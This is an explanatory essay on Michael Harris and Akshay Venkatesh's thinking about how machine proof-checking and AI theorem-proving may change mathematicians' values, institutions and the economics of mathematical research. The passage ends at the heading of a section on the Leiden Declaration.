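# Michael Harris and Akshay Venkatesh on automation and the future of mathematical research

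## How did Harris and Venkatesh come to write about automation?

The automation, or mechanization, of mathematics is the use of machines to check proofs, find them, or propose conjectures, which are statements that mathematicians suspect are true but have not proved. Programs have done some of this work since the 1950s. By the early 2020s they were good enough that several well-known mathematicians, including Akshay Venkatesh and Michael Harris, began to ask publicly how programs would affect their subject. Venkatesh wrote an essay on the question in 2021 and made it the subject of a conference held in his honour the following year. Harris helped organise the conference and wrote about it in his newsletter. He, Venkatesh and four others then edited a collection of articles on machines and mathematics.

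Venkatesh is a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. In 2018 he won the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute, in *Geordie Williamson speaks at 2022 Fields Medal Symposium*, counts him as the second Australian to win it. He works mainly in number theory, the study of whole numbers and the equations they satisfy, but he often applies methods in areas where nobody had thought to use them. The Fields Institute (2022), in *Public Opening of the 2022 Fields Medal Symposium*, called him one of the "great connectors" of mathematics.

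Harris, also a number theorist, is a professor at Columbia University and had already written about his profession for general readers in *Mathematics Without Apologies*. His interest in machines predates the conference. In October 2019 he joined a public discussion of mechanization, and Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, relayed one of his remarks in van Doorn's online thread *Mechanization Roundtable* (2019). Harris had said that if people explained the Langlands programme (a vast web of conjectures linking number theory to other fields) to computers, the computers might reply that it did not interest them. In January 2021 he gave a talk, *Should human beings be permitted to practice mathematics unaccompanied?* (2021), on whether colleagues would soon treat machine checking as obligatory. His newsletter, Silicon Reckoner, which he calls "opinionated", covers the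 same subject. More recently he was one of sixteen people who began drafting the Leiden Declaration, a statement of principles on AI and mathematics published in June 2026, as he recounts in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026).

### Proofs, and programs that check them

A mathematical proof is an argument that rules out every exception. Euclid gave a short proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. If you multiply together all the primes in any finite list and add one, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so none of them is a factor of it. But every whole number above one has a prime factor, so the result must have one that isn't on the list, which means no finite list contains every prime.

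Most readers can hold that whole argument in their heads and also check it line by line. The anthropologist Ochigame (2023), in *Automated Mathematics and the Reconfiguration of Proof and Labor*, treats these as two separate ideals and takes their names from the philosopher Ian Hacking. The Cartesian ideal is total understanding, with the whole proof present to the mind at once. The Leibnizian ideal is a proof spelled out so fully that anyone could verify it mechanically. Research papers seldom reach either. Authors skip steps they expect a specialist to fill in, and hardly anyone traces a published argument back to the axioms, the basic assumptions from which the rest of mathematics follows. In practice, a proof counts as valid when mathematicians believe that every step would survive a check, a belief they form through referees, seminars and the word of people they trust. The category theorist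 Cheng (2024), in *How Machines Can Make Mathematics More Congressive*, writes that "secretly mathematicians all know that we don't write completely rigorous proofs".

A formal proof spells out every definition and every step in symbols, and each step has to follow a fixed rule that a computer can check. Logicians established early in the twentieth century that ordinary mathematics could take this form in principle. The software that makes it possible in practice, called a proof assistant, dates from around 1970, according to Avigad (2023) in *Mathematics and the formal turn*. A person (or, lately, an AI system) writes a proof in something like a programming language, and the assistant accepts or rejects it. Lean is one such program. By 2023, its shared library of checked results covered essentially all the mathematics in an undergraduate degree, according to Buzzard (2024) in *Mathematical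 Reasoning and the Computer*.

Writing formal proofs is laborious. Buzzard gives the example of an identity taught in school, (x + y)³ = x³ + 3x²y + 3xy² + y³. Proving it directly from the axioms of algebra takes surprisingly long, because one has to justify every reordering and re-bracketing of eight terms. Proof assistants include small routines, called tactics, that handle such steps in one line, but when Buzzard was writing, a formal proof still took even an expert far longer than an ordinary one.

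The software also cannot check whether the statement it has verified is the one mathematicians had in mind, so a human reader has to do that. Ochigame describes how Buzzard, Johan Commelin and Patrick Massot needed thousands of lines of Lean just to define perfectoid spaces, which the German mathematician Peter Scholze had introduced. They then had to read the code closely against Scholze's paper to satisfy themselves that the two matched.

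Kepler's conjecture is the clearest example of what mathematicians gain from the work of formalizing a proof. It states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales proved it with Samuel Ferguson, but the proof relied on heavy computer calculation, and the *Annals of Mathematics* would publish it only with a disclaimer that the referees could not be completely certain of it. Hales then assembled a team to rewrite the whole argument as a formal proof. Avigad reports that the team corrected hundreds of small errors and one major one. The finished proof passed the computer's check, and the disclaimer is now gone.

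Hales and Ferguson already had a proof when that project began. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, as Cheng says any mathematics student knows. A checker has to decide whether each line follows from the ones before it, but a program looking for a proof has to choose the next line, and Buzzard notes that there are infinitely many options. The program also can't measure its progress, because there is no agreed way to tell whether a partial proof is going well. Programs that search for proofs, known as automated theorem provers, had succeeded mainly where the axioms were few and simple. In 1996 William McCune used one to settle a question about Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false, that had been open since the 1930s. In 2012 another program helped two mathematicians prove a result about structures resembling groups. The proof runs to more than 30,000 lines, or about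 a thousand pages in readable form, and Buzzard doubts that anyone will ever read it all.

### The Toronto symposium

Venkatesh wrote an essay imagining the arrival of a theorem-proving machine, which he names Aleph(0). The essay had been in circulation for about a year when Woit (2022) pointed his blog's readers to it in *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?*. By then it was linked to a conference. The Fields Institute in Toronto has regularly held a symposium for a recent Fields medallist since 2012, normally to explore and celebrate the medallist's own results. According to Skuse's *OK Google, Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, when Venkatesh's turn came he said "we have enough math talks" and asked that the meeting consider how technology was affecting mathematics. The institute held the meeting from 17 to 19 October 2022 under the title "The Changing Face of Mathematical Research".

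Harris was one of the event's organisers and published two consecutive essays in his newsletter to prepare for it. Woit, who works in the same department as Harris, asked colleagues what they thought of this activity, and the most common reply was to wonder why the people involved were not proving theorems instead.

About half the speakers and participants came to Toronto and the others joined by video. Harris writes in Silicon Reckoner's *Notes from the 2022 Fields Medal Symposium* that they included computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists, and that number theorists were somewhat over-represented among the mathematicians. Most of those taking part took up points from Venkatesh's essay. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, planned to argue that a program unable to tell interesting statements from boring ones would be very limited in what it could prove, according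 to his abstract for *Is mathematical interest just a matter of taste?*. Ochigame's *Tacit knowledge and partial automation in mathematics* dealt partly with the "folklore" of unpublished results that specialists pass among themselves. Geordie Williamson, of the University of Sydney, gave a crash course in deep learning, the training of neural networks on large sets of examples. The institute served lunch every day, which kept people talking, and Venkatesh wrote to Harris afterwards that the symposium had felt like "a three-day long conversation amongst the participants".

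Harris then collected impressions from nine of those who took part. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, cautioned that when people in his field say an AI system "does" something, it may succeed only one time in five, and on elementary problems. He thought machine learning was an interesting new tool for experimental mathematics, but that its power was still to be determined. Avigad, who had been publicly optimistic, conceded that the pessimists had good reasons for concern. He drew a comparison with smartphones, which are here to stay but have also done harm that people might have anticipated. Simon DeDeo, of Carnegie Mellon University, was surprised by how much serious mathematicians worried about the reliability of their own field. He dreaded the discovery of major errors in some critical part of it, after which newcomers would face even more suspicion than they do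 now. Formal proofs might prevent that, and might also help outsiders get their work considered. Andrew Granville, a number theorist in Montreal, firmly rejected the idea that work like Williamson's was really computer science, and listed a series of famous pieces of number theory that had begun with calculations.

### The Bulletin collection

Three of those nine, Granville, Maia Fraser and Colin McLarty, went on to edit the Bulletin collection with Harris, Venkatesh and Emily Riehl. The *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, which publishes expository articles for mathematicians who are not experts in the topic, ran the collection in two issues, April and July 2024. Adem (2024), in *A Note from the Chief Editor*, credits Granville in particular with bringing it together. In February 2024, Chambert-Loir (2024), in *Bulletin of the AMS issue*, posted the first nine titles to a forum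 for Lean users. Their subjects ranged from school word problems to alternative foundations for mathematics. Venkatesh contributed *Some thoughts on automation and mathematical research*, and Harris contributed *Automation compels mathematicians to reflect on our values* (2024), in which he criticizes his colleagues for ignoring the wider debate about technology.

The contributors' attitudes differed widely. Buzzard declined to speculate and surveyed what already existed, but he urged mathematicians to stay at the forefront of research that was mostly happening in technology companies and computer science departments. Avigad described many practical uses for proof assistants but still found it easy to defend the view that machines would not change the essence of mathematics, because the subject has always been about finding abstractions that help people think and agree. On that view, anyone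 using technology for other ends is "probably not doing mathematics". Cheng welcomed the machines because she expected them to open mathematics to people its competitive habits had kept out. She said that if one ever did her job better than she could, she would "retire from math and become a pianist, with great joy". Ochigame asked what would happen if a program proved an important theorem in a way no human could follow, and thought it far from obvious that mathematicians would accept such a proof on trust.

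When they wrote, that question was still hypothetical. Computers had become impressively good at checking proofs. In December 2020 Scholze had challenged users of proof assistants to verify a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen, because he was unsure of part of the argument. Within six months they had confirmed that part, and they finished the whole proof on 14 July 2022, three months before the Toronto meeting. But in 2023 Ochigame knew of no important theorem that a program had found first with only limited human guidance. The best-known successes in finding new mathematics came from people working with programs. In one, researchers from DeepMind and Oxford trained a neural network on a huge table of knots and noticed that it could predict each knot's signature, a whole number, from measurements of the knot's geometry. They worked out which measurements mattered most to the prediction,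 made a conjecture that turned out to be false, then made another and proved it. Davis argued that ordinary statistics would probably have worked as well as the neural network.

Language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, were weaker still. Buzzard judged that AI systems that wrote formal proofs were at the level of a strong schoolchild or an average first-year undergraduate. ChatGPT could reproduce Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, but when a user asked it to show that infinitely many primes end in 7, it was liable to adapt the same method incorrectly. It would multiply the known primes together, multiply the result by ten, add seven, and assert that the new number must have a prime factor ending in 7. But a number ending in 7 need not have such a factor, since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3. Buzzard thought a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest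 for top school students, was surely at least a few years off. A DeepMind system reached the silver-medal standard in July 2024, the month of the collection's second issue, and a successor reached gold a year later.

Opinion remained divided. More than two years after the symposium, Fraser told Skuse that machines would quite likely be able to prove most of the theorems that pure mathematicians prove, and that too many of her colleagues were "asleep at the wheel". Buzzard told Skuse that anyone who believed the hype would expect that in 2026 a machine would prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed. He was "slightly sceptical".

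At the end of 2026, a general-purpose model can get a perfect Olympiad score on demand, and another has independently disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, as the mathematician Alex Kontorovich described in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026). In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker describes twice delaying writing about the subject, first because of news of a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and a week later because of news of an AI-assisted solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous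 problem* (2026).

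## How does Venkatesh think automation will change what mathematicians value?

Venkatesh expects machines to change mathematics largely by changing what mathematicians think is worth doing. In his essay in the Bulletin collection, *Some thoughts on automation and mathematical research*, he imagines a machine that can prove theorems and asks how it would affect mathematicians. Much of the effect depends on how they agree on which results matter more. They base that agreement partly on what they find hard, so a machine that makes hard things easy is likely to disturb it.

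### The Aleph(0) thought experiment

The name Aleph(0) recalls AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. In the essay's opening premise, which Woit quotes in *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?*, Aleph(0) teaches itself school and college mathematics and works through every exercise in a well-known series of graduate textbooks. The next morning, mathematicians download its "children" and run them on their own computers. Venkatesh then asks what happens over the following decade or so.

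This assumes that the machine starts with a full graduate education, but real programs have improved unevenly. Fraser, writing in Silicon Reckoner after the Toronto symposium, liked how Ochigame had divided the machine's arrival into stages. Aleph(0) might first only check known proofs, then find new proofs that people can easily follow, and later find ones they can't.

The story also assumes that every mathematician gets a copy. In a discussion that Quanta Magazine recorded at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, an audience member worried that private companies control AI and that access to the best models increasingly depends on money. Kontorovich replied that groups building open alternatives, including his own, were behind but catching up. Unequal access matters for Venkatesh's argument because mathematicians can hardly share a sense of what is difficult if some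 have much better machines than others.

Venkatesh deliberately leaves out the possibility that Aleph(0) might reach mathematics no human could comprehend, because he is concerned only with the effect on humans. He compares this possibility to "the proverbial tree falling in an unpopulated forest". Gamburd (2026), a mathematician at the City University of New York, quotes the comparison in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* and thinks the tree has now fallen in a forest where people still live. He is referring to the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026, which runs to 166 pages and 616,000 lines of Lean. As far as he knew when he wrote, nobody had read it in full.

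### How mathematicians agree on what matters

A physicist can defend quantum theory by pointing to a transistor, as DeDeo remarked in Silicon Reckoner. Pure mathematicians seldom have a comparable example, so they must decide among themselves which problems are worth working on. Ochigame's abstract for the Fields Institute credits Venkatesh's essay with drawing attention to how they do this.

The essay puts particular weight on centrality. A conjecture gains value when it is "linked with many other questions of (prior) importance" (quoted in DeDeo, 2023, *AlephZero and Mathematical Experience*). Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2, is a good example. Kontorovich told the congress that the theorem has no consequences in itself. But people who worked on it learned that in some larger number systems a number can break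 into prime factors in more than one way, and the eventual proof relied on a deep connection between two distant parts of mathematics. Peter Shor, known for his work on quantum computing, commented on Woit's post that a connection to another area was almost the only sure sign he could think of that a line of research had been worthwhile. He wondered whether such connections would keep turning up if computers chose the directions of research.

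DeDeo argues that someone has to get stuck before anyone can know that a connection is important. Suppose a mathematician fails for months to prove theorem B, then finds that theorem A gets her past the obstacle. She now knows from experience how valuable A is, and her colleagues mostly take her word for it. DeDeo says his own admiration for the Langlands programme is second-hand in this way, like praising the prose of a book he hasn't read.

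When a program finds a proof of B, nobody has that experience. One could list the theorems the proof uses, but the list would be very long and mix deep results with trivial ones. One could also score how central theorem A is to the proof. DeDeo thinks that relying on such scores would lead to "a kind of zombie mathematics", in which people celebrate a theorem for its score even though it has not changed how anyone thinks. He does not expect this, because mathematicians will keep looking for new ideas and get stuck in new places. At the congress, Venkatesh similarly warned against substituting numbers for what really interests mathematicians.

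Mathematicians also give status to people and fields, partly for solving problems that others found hard. Williamson told Silicon Reckoner that status was one of the main themes of Venkatesh's essay, and that he had never really thought of it as a driving force in mathematics. He had long felt that some colleagues were needlessly dismissive of computation. After the symposium, he attributed this more to insecurity about their status than to any judgement of the work's depth.

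*The prestige and status of research fields within mathematics* (2020) also notes that a field's status influences whether universities invest in it and governments fund it, and that status can vary over time and between countries. An audience member at the congress complained that applications for graduate places and jobs seem to depend only on how much people publish and how hard their problems are. Kontorovich disagreed, at least about his own practice, saying that he goes straight to the letters of recommendation.

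### What happens when a hard problem becomes easy

If a problem's status comes partly from its difficulty, a machine can lower the problem's value without changing its content. Vakil, a Stanford mathematician and president of the American Mathematical Society, told the congress that the first time a model answers a question is exciting, but the seventh time is far less so. He also said that advisers have traditionally asked graduate students to take a theorem known to hold in one situation and adapt it to a slightly different one. This is good training because the student has to really understand the original theorem. Models can now do this, and Vakil thinks it is right to give them such problems, though he worries about what students will do instead.

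DeDeo's example is the Four Colour Theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. The problem dates from 1852, and many people had failed to solve it by 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced it to fewer than two thousand cases and checked each one by computer. A mathematician who has written a book about the theorem explained Appel and Haken's method in a comment on Woit's post. They collected techniques that tended to work on particular kinds of case, then programmed the computer to split the problem into cases that one of these techniques should settle. When the techniques failed on a case, they adjusted the rules for splitting and tried again, until every case could be settled.

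People could not enjoy reading the proof. Gamburd relates that two years later Haken told a congress in Helsinki that the computer could print the whole thing on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?" According to Ochigame, when several proofs are equally valid, mathematicians tend to prefer one that is short, that many people can understand, and that doesn't need a computer. But DeDeo's understanding was that having even an inelegant proof had made the search for a human one less appealing.

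Before 1976, anyone who found a human proof would have become famous for settling a well-known question. After 1976, the same proof would have taken just as much work, but it would have earned less recognition because it would only have explained a fact that everyone already accepted. The explanation was still just as scarce, so the reward seems to have been largely for being first to establish the result.

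This is only one case, though, and DeDeo was repeating what he had heard from others. Mathematicians may have had no promising ideas for a human proof. Granville, who called the theorem "that old trope", objected to treating it as an exception when mathematics is full of important computations. Some of those computations made people more interested in a problem. In the early 1960s, Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer ran calculations on elliptic curves, a family of equations central to number theory, and used the results to formulate a conjecture that is now among the most famous in mathematics. Similarly, after an AI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances in the plane in 2026, Kontorovich said that human mathematicians had taken about a week to use ideas from its solution to settle the sum-product problem, another well-known question. By the standard of centrality, that connection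 made the machine's result more valuable.

Automation could push values in either direction, depending on whether a machine's answer closes a subject or gives people something to work with. It can also do both at once. Vakil said he was glad that nobody now needs to compile long tables of numbers, as Carl Friedrich Gauss did around 1800. Kontorovich replied that without those tables Gauss might never have noticed how the frequency of primes is related to the logarithm.

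Venkatesh also thinks that automation could change the concepts mathematicians think with. Machines and concepts "compete for a similar function", in a phrase that Gamburd quotes. A concept such as "group", which captures what different kinds of symmetry have in common, lets a person deal with many cases at once without working through each one. If a machine can work through the cases easily, mathematicians have less need for the concept. Venkatesh suggested that they might rewrite their conceptual language so thoroughly that a mathematician working today and one from the near future would struggle to understand each other. He returned to this idea in a 2025 essay, *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*.

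### Conservation of difficulty

Mathematicians use their sense of difficulty to catch mistakes as well as to rank results. At the symposium, DeDeo learned a rule of thumb called "conservation of difficulty", which he thought he had heard from Venkatesh. The rule is that if a lemma (a minor result used as a step towards a bigger one) suddenly lets you prove something you "don't deserve to", the lemma is probably wrong.

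ChatGPT's failed attempt to prove that infinitely many primes end in 7 contains a lemma of this sort, that every number ending in 7 has a prime factor ending in 7. If the lemma were true, a small change to Euclid's argument would prove the theorem in a few lines. But the theorem is a special case of one that Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet needed powerful new methods to prove in 1837. A number theorist who knew this would distrust the lemma before finding anything wrong with it.

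A machine doesn't need this kind of suspicion. In standard logic, any statement follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion), so a program can keep drawing consequences from a false lemma until it reaches something plainly absurd. In this case, the number 27, whose only prime factor is 3, is enough to produce one. DeDeo argues that such an absurdity is much easier to recognise than a result that merely seems too easy. A proof assistant would not even accept the lemma without a proof.

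The gain in reliability could have a drawback. In his Bulletin article, DeDeo describes how mathematicians sometimes make progress by temporarily leaving a mistake in place. One of the article's reviewers told him that he sometimes assumes an object exists even though his description of it may be wrong. He uses it to get through the interesting part of an argument, then repairs the description once he knows what the object has to do. Solomon Lefschetz published an incorrect proof in 1924 that led to a new field. DeDeo also wondered whether conservation of difficulty helps form mathematicians' taste. If it does, people who rely on a machine to catch their errors will get less practice at judging how difficult a result should be to prove.

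### Do the values change, or only the proxies?

All this assumes that mathematicians' values can change, which Vakil questioned at the 2026 congress. Venkatesh had just said he wasn't sure that defining mathematics by its proofs matched what mathematicians value. Vakil agreed, but added, "This is not a change." In Vakil's view, mathematicians have always wanted human understanding and have used various proxies for it, and new technology is making them examine those proxies.

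Proving a hard theorem used to be good evidence of understanding. Gamburd points out that publication once announced a result, identified the people who had found it, and demonstrated that they understood it. Nobody needed to separate these functions while only someone who understood a deep theorem could prove it. Now that a machine can produce the proof, mathematicians need other evidence of understanding, though in Vakil's view understanding is still what they are looking for.

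Collas (2026) makes much the same point in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describing human understanding as the product of mathematical work, and theorems and proofs as its "residue". The idea predates the current technology. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) traces it to Terence Tao and to William Thurston, who died in 2012.

When one of the hosts asked Venkatesh whether he cared if a proof came from a machine, he said he saw no reason why a machine couldn't produce something he found interesting. But he expected that using machines would change what mathematicians find interesting "very rapidly", so he saw little point in asking whether machines can meet today's values. Gowers took more or less that approach a few weeks later when, as Gamburd reports, he proposed a test for machine mathematics. He wanted to see theorems proved by methods that are new and surprising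 but come to seem beautiful and natural in hindsight. If Venkatesh is right, people who have grown up with the machines may disagree with Gowers about which methods seem natural.

The two positions are closer than they first appear. Vakil said a little later that "we're gonna change what we value", while insisting that the long-term goals stay the same. Venkatesh's doubt about defining mathematics by its proofs implies that the profession may have organised itself around something other than what its members care about. We would expect this if mathematicians had rewarded a proxy for so long that it no longer matched the values behind it.

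Vakil's claim is hard to test as it stands, because anyone can describe a change in values as a change in proxies, and there is some historical evidence against it. When someone asked the panel whether AI would lead mathematicians to think more highly of teaching and exposition, Venkatesh said "yes, for sure", and Vakil said all three panellists would have pushed for that before AI. But Kontorovich recalled that G. H. Hardy, one of the leading British mathematicians of the last century, had dismissed exposition as work for lesser men. Hardy seems to have meant it, and if a good part of the profession once agreed with him, then at least some mathematicians valued sharing understanding less than Vakil suggests.

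Most of the changes so far fit either view. Vakil's department now interviews graduate school applicants to see what they actually understand, and Venkatesh is considering the same for postdoctoral researchers. The Leiden Declaration asks authors to disclose their use of language models, track down earlier work that a model failed to cite, and provide formal proofs where feasible. These are new ways of checking who did the work and whether it is correct, and mathematicians could adopt all of them without changing how much they value any theorem.

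The Navier–Stokes problem may be more revealing. Before the machine's proof appeared, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years building similar solutions by hand for simpler equations. If mathematicians keep working towards a proof that they can explain to one another, and reward whoever finds it, that would support Vakil's view, since they would still want to understand the problem after it had been solved. If they lose interest, as DeDeo believes they did with the Four Colour Theorem, that would suggest that much of the problem's value came from its being unsolved. Testing the rest of Venkatesh's prediction will take longer, because it would mean asking mathematicians who trained with these machines which of today's admired theorems they still find interesting once they understand them.

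## What does Harris take from Venkatesh, and what does he add?

Harris agrees with Venkatesh that the most important effects of automation will be on what mathematicians value. He also asks who built Aleph(0) and what they expect in return, questions that Venkatesh leaves aside in his thought experiment.

### Mathematics as a way of life

Harris acknowledged his debt to Venkatesh in a remark he prepared for the opening of the Toronto symposium and later printed in Silicon Reckoner. He wrote that Venkatesh's attention to value makes it possible to see mathematics as a "complex way of life". He contrasted this with what he called a neoliberal vision, in which mathematicians produce theorems as goods for a hypothetical market.

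The two pictures lead to different judgements of Aleph(0). If the product of mathematics is theorems, the machine is a better way to produce them, and anyone who objects is defending a method that takes more work than necessary. But if mathematics is a way of life, it also includes the teaching, the seminars and the months of being stuck, and a machine that supplies the theorems might still leave it worse off.

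When several people asked Harris what he meant by the phrase, he explained in a note that he wanted people to think of mathematics as inseparable from the institutions, histories, narratives and material culture that shape it, and that he had no classification of ways of life in mind. He referred them to Ochigame's lecture for a fuller account. His explanation is still rather loose. Hardy's contempt for exposition was also part of the mathematical way of life, so no one can tell from the phrase alone which parts are worth keeping.

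Harris had been working towards this position since 2021, the year Venkatesh wrote his essay. In the first post of Silicon Reckoner, he observed that practically everything mathematicians had written about mechanization treated it as a way to make mathematics better at achieving its goals, but that mechanization also redefines those goals. If the changes are as radical as its supporters claim, "mathematics" will mean something different afterwards, so he called it "literally nonsensical" to ask whether mechanization will make mathematics better. Venkatesh came close to this view when he told the 2026 congress that he saw little point in asking whether machines can meet today's values.

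"Nonsensical" seems too strong, because some goals will probably survive. When users of Lean confirmed the argument Scholze was unsure of, for example, they gave him something he already wanted. Harris's point is stronger for larger changes, such as a future in which hardly anyone tries to prove theorems. He accepts that people can ask whether such a future would be good, but denies that they can use the present standards of mathematics to answer, so he turns to ethics and politics.

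Harris had written that pure mathematicians value their work for the understanding it gives them, and that "the logic of the market" does not set its worth. Filippo Nuccio complained on the Lean users' forum that Harris had no right to speak for all of them, and Harris agreed in Silicon Reckoner's *Replies to my fan mail*. He had condemned the sentence himself eleven months before Nuccio did, calling it an "abusive and rather underhanded" way of defining the pure mathematician by an unrealistic ideal. He had agreed to be quoted in a *Quanta* article only if it included the sentence, because he was tired of being cast as the token sceptic, but the magazine cut it before publication. He still thinks the sentence contains more than a kernel of truth.

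This concession weakens his argument less than one might expect, because mathematicians who disagree about what their subject is for have all the more reason to want to settle the matter among themselves. In the same post, Harris says he has no objection to people who find writing formal proofs enjoyable or enlightening, though the activity bores him. He opposes those who maintain that mathematicians are wrong not to adopt formal proof and will eventually have to.

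The other remark he prepared for Toronto was that the most immediate danger to human mathematics was the automation of teaching rather than research. Universities employ mathematicians largely because students need to learn mathematics, and many graduate students support themselves as teaching assistants. Even if no machine could prove a theorem, a university whose classes were taught by software would no longer need the assistants or most of the faculty, and their research would end when they lost their jobs.

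Machines have since advanced in research faster than this ordering would suggest. But a new proof doesn't by itself put anyone out of work, and Harris was talking about the institutions that pay people to do mathematics, which are certainly fragile. In *Knowledge Collapse*, his June 2026 essay for Boston Review, he notes that cuts to graduate programmes left the United States with 200 fewer mathematics PhDs that year. He blames the cuts rather than teaching software, so the figure shows how heavily research depends on university budgets, but not that automation has begun to shrink them.

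### Are mathematicians still in charge?

Avigad ended his Toronto lecture by urging mathematicians to live their mathematical lives deliberately, a phrase he adapted from Henry David Thoreau's *Walden*. Fraser understood this as a call for balance, neither rejecting changes by reflex nor pursuing them recklessly. Harris liked the phrase and promised a whole essay on it. In his Bulletin article, *Automation compels mathematicians to reflect on our values*, he argues that his colleagues fail to "live deliberately" because they contemplate a mechanical future for mathematics while ignoring the arguments about technology and AI in the wider society.

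Avigad said in public that "it's just technology; we are still in charge", before he conceded that the pessimists had a point. Harris doubts that mathematicians behave like people in charge. In 2023 he took notes on a three-day US National Academies workshop about AI and mathematical reasoning, and graded the talks on five criteria, including access, democracy and "cluefulness". The mathematicians scored poorly on all five. He recalled in Silicon Reckoner in July 2026 that most of them spoke of AI as something that had happened to mathematics, whereas the computer scientists knew that people had made it happen.

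That post also describes an incident on which he and Avigad agreed. The *New York Times* had reported in June that an AI company, MathInc, had scooped mathematicians who had spent years on a problem. At a meeting held by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, Avigad told the company's Jesse Han that what it had done "wasn't good for anybody". Mathematicians had no means of stopping Han, who responded that the hostility had hardened his resolve to "formalize all of mathematics".

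Competition can also limit people's choices without any confrontation. Harris quotes a blog post by Buzzard about a professor at Imperial who thought graduate students were crazy to pay $200 a month for the best models. Buzzard told him that any PhD student who was not paying was crazy. Harvard was already giving its doctoral students free access to one of these models. Any student may refuse to use them, but refusing becomes a greater disadvantage as more students accept.

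Harris feels the attraction himself. He has thought of questions that he finds interesting and believes current models could answer, if he could overcome his "moral repugnance". He remembers eating a lot of New York pizza in the 1980s, when the Mafia was involved in the business, without pangs of conscience. He writes that mathematics may come to feel like that, "and maybe that will be all right".

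Gowers, in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, is more confident that mathematicians have power. If a technology company produced a lot of research that they found uninteresting, he does not think its money could change their minds. Instead, he sees mathematicians pointing out that a system can do one thing but not another, and companies taking this as a challenge. Venkatesh's argument gives some reason to doubt that this is enough. If a company's machine changes which problems are hard, mathematicians may sincerely change their minds about what is interesting, without the company having to persuade anyone.

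### The companies and the gift economy

In *Silicon Reckoner*, Harris (2025) posted the slides of a talk called "Mechanization of mathematics: who decides?". He believes that companies with aims other than mathematics now do much of the deciding. In Boston Review he gives them two motives. They regard mathematics as the purest form of reasoning, so they see mastering it as a necessary step towards artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at all intellectual work. They also want the prestige of solving famous problems, because it brings investment. He put the second point more bluntly to the news agency AFP, describing "a competition to the death" among the main laboratories, which use mathematics to attract the money each needs to survive (The Star, *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*, 2026).

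Companies also have a technical motive, which Harris and his co-authors explain in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). Because formal proofs need no human checker, a company can generate enormous numbers of problems, have its model attempt them, and train the model on the results. The companies hope that the model's skill will carry over to reasoning in general, though the drafters point out that this is an assumption. If it's correct, the companies would have good reason to work on mathematics even if it attracted no public attention.

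Harris contrasts this with a gift economy. Mathematicians publish their proofs, definitions and diagrams for anyone to use, and he argues that anything that can't be freely shared doesn't count as mathematics. He also calls mathematical research one of the few remaining kinds of unalienated labour. In Karl Marx's sense, labour is alienated when someone else owns the product and the worker has no say in what becomes of it. Mathematicians mostly choose their own problems, and they do so because they enjoy it. The Belgian mathematician Pierre Deligne recalled that he chose his career when he learned that one could earn a living "by playing".

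Harris's example of the alternative is an email his department received in January 2026. A firm called Handshake AI offered senior researchers between $185 and $400 an hour, for about ten hours a week, to help train a model to read and summarize scientific papers. The results would belong to the company that commissioned the project, and Harris presumes the researchers would never learn its name. He compares them with people who tag images on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who have no claim on what they make either, though some of them have earned less than $2 an hour.

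Secrecy troubles Harris as much as ownership. He once thought he would happily use a neural network for a project in his own field. Then he heard of a colleague who shared his reservations about DeepMind's work with mathematicians but could not voice them because he or she had signed a non-disclosure agreement with a prominent Silicon Valley company. Harris decided against any dealings with Google or other Silicon Valley companies.

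The contrast between gift and market is less clear than he makes it. Mathematicians who give their theorems away receive status in return, and with it jobs and prizes, so the gift economy relies on rewards that Venkatesh expects automation to disturb. AI companies often publish the proofs their models find but keep secret how they trained the models. In March 2026 Aletheia, a DeepMind system, proved a theorem in algebraic geometry, reportedly without human help. Twenty-eight people had signed the article introducing the system, about a quarter of them mathematicians, and Harris asks how much of its autonomy came from the hidden work of experts like those Handshake was recruiting.

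Paid experts may contribute little to the models' mathematical ability. Tony Feng, a mathematician with long experience of these models, told Harris that people overestimate how much of that ability comes from deliberate training. When Feng trained models himself, he passed on none of his own expertise. He thinks the ability comes, to a first approximation, from matching statistical patterns on a huge scale. Harris prints this reply in Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, next to an answer from Claude that puts more weight on practice with problems whose answers a computer can check. On either account, the paid experts matter less than Harris suspected. But if Feng is right, much of the ability presumably comes from text that people had already written, including papers that mathematicians gave away for one another's use.

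Gowers doesn't see what right a company infringes by training on those papers. Mathematicians are usually delighted when someone learns from their work, so why should they mind if a machine does? The idea of a gift economy suggests an answer. A student who learns from a paper will generally publish what comes of it, and so give something back to the field. By contrast, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described a future in which people buy intelligence from companies like his "on a meter". The gift-economy argument is weaker against a laboratory that releases its model for anyone to use, and it would not justify keeping published mathematics away from machines in general.

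### The Leiden Declaration

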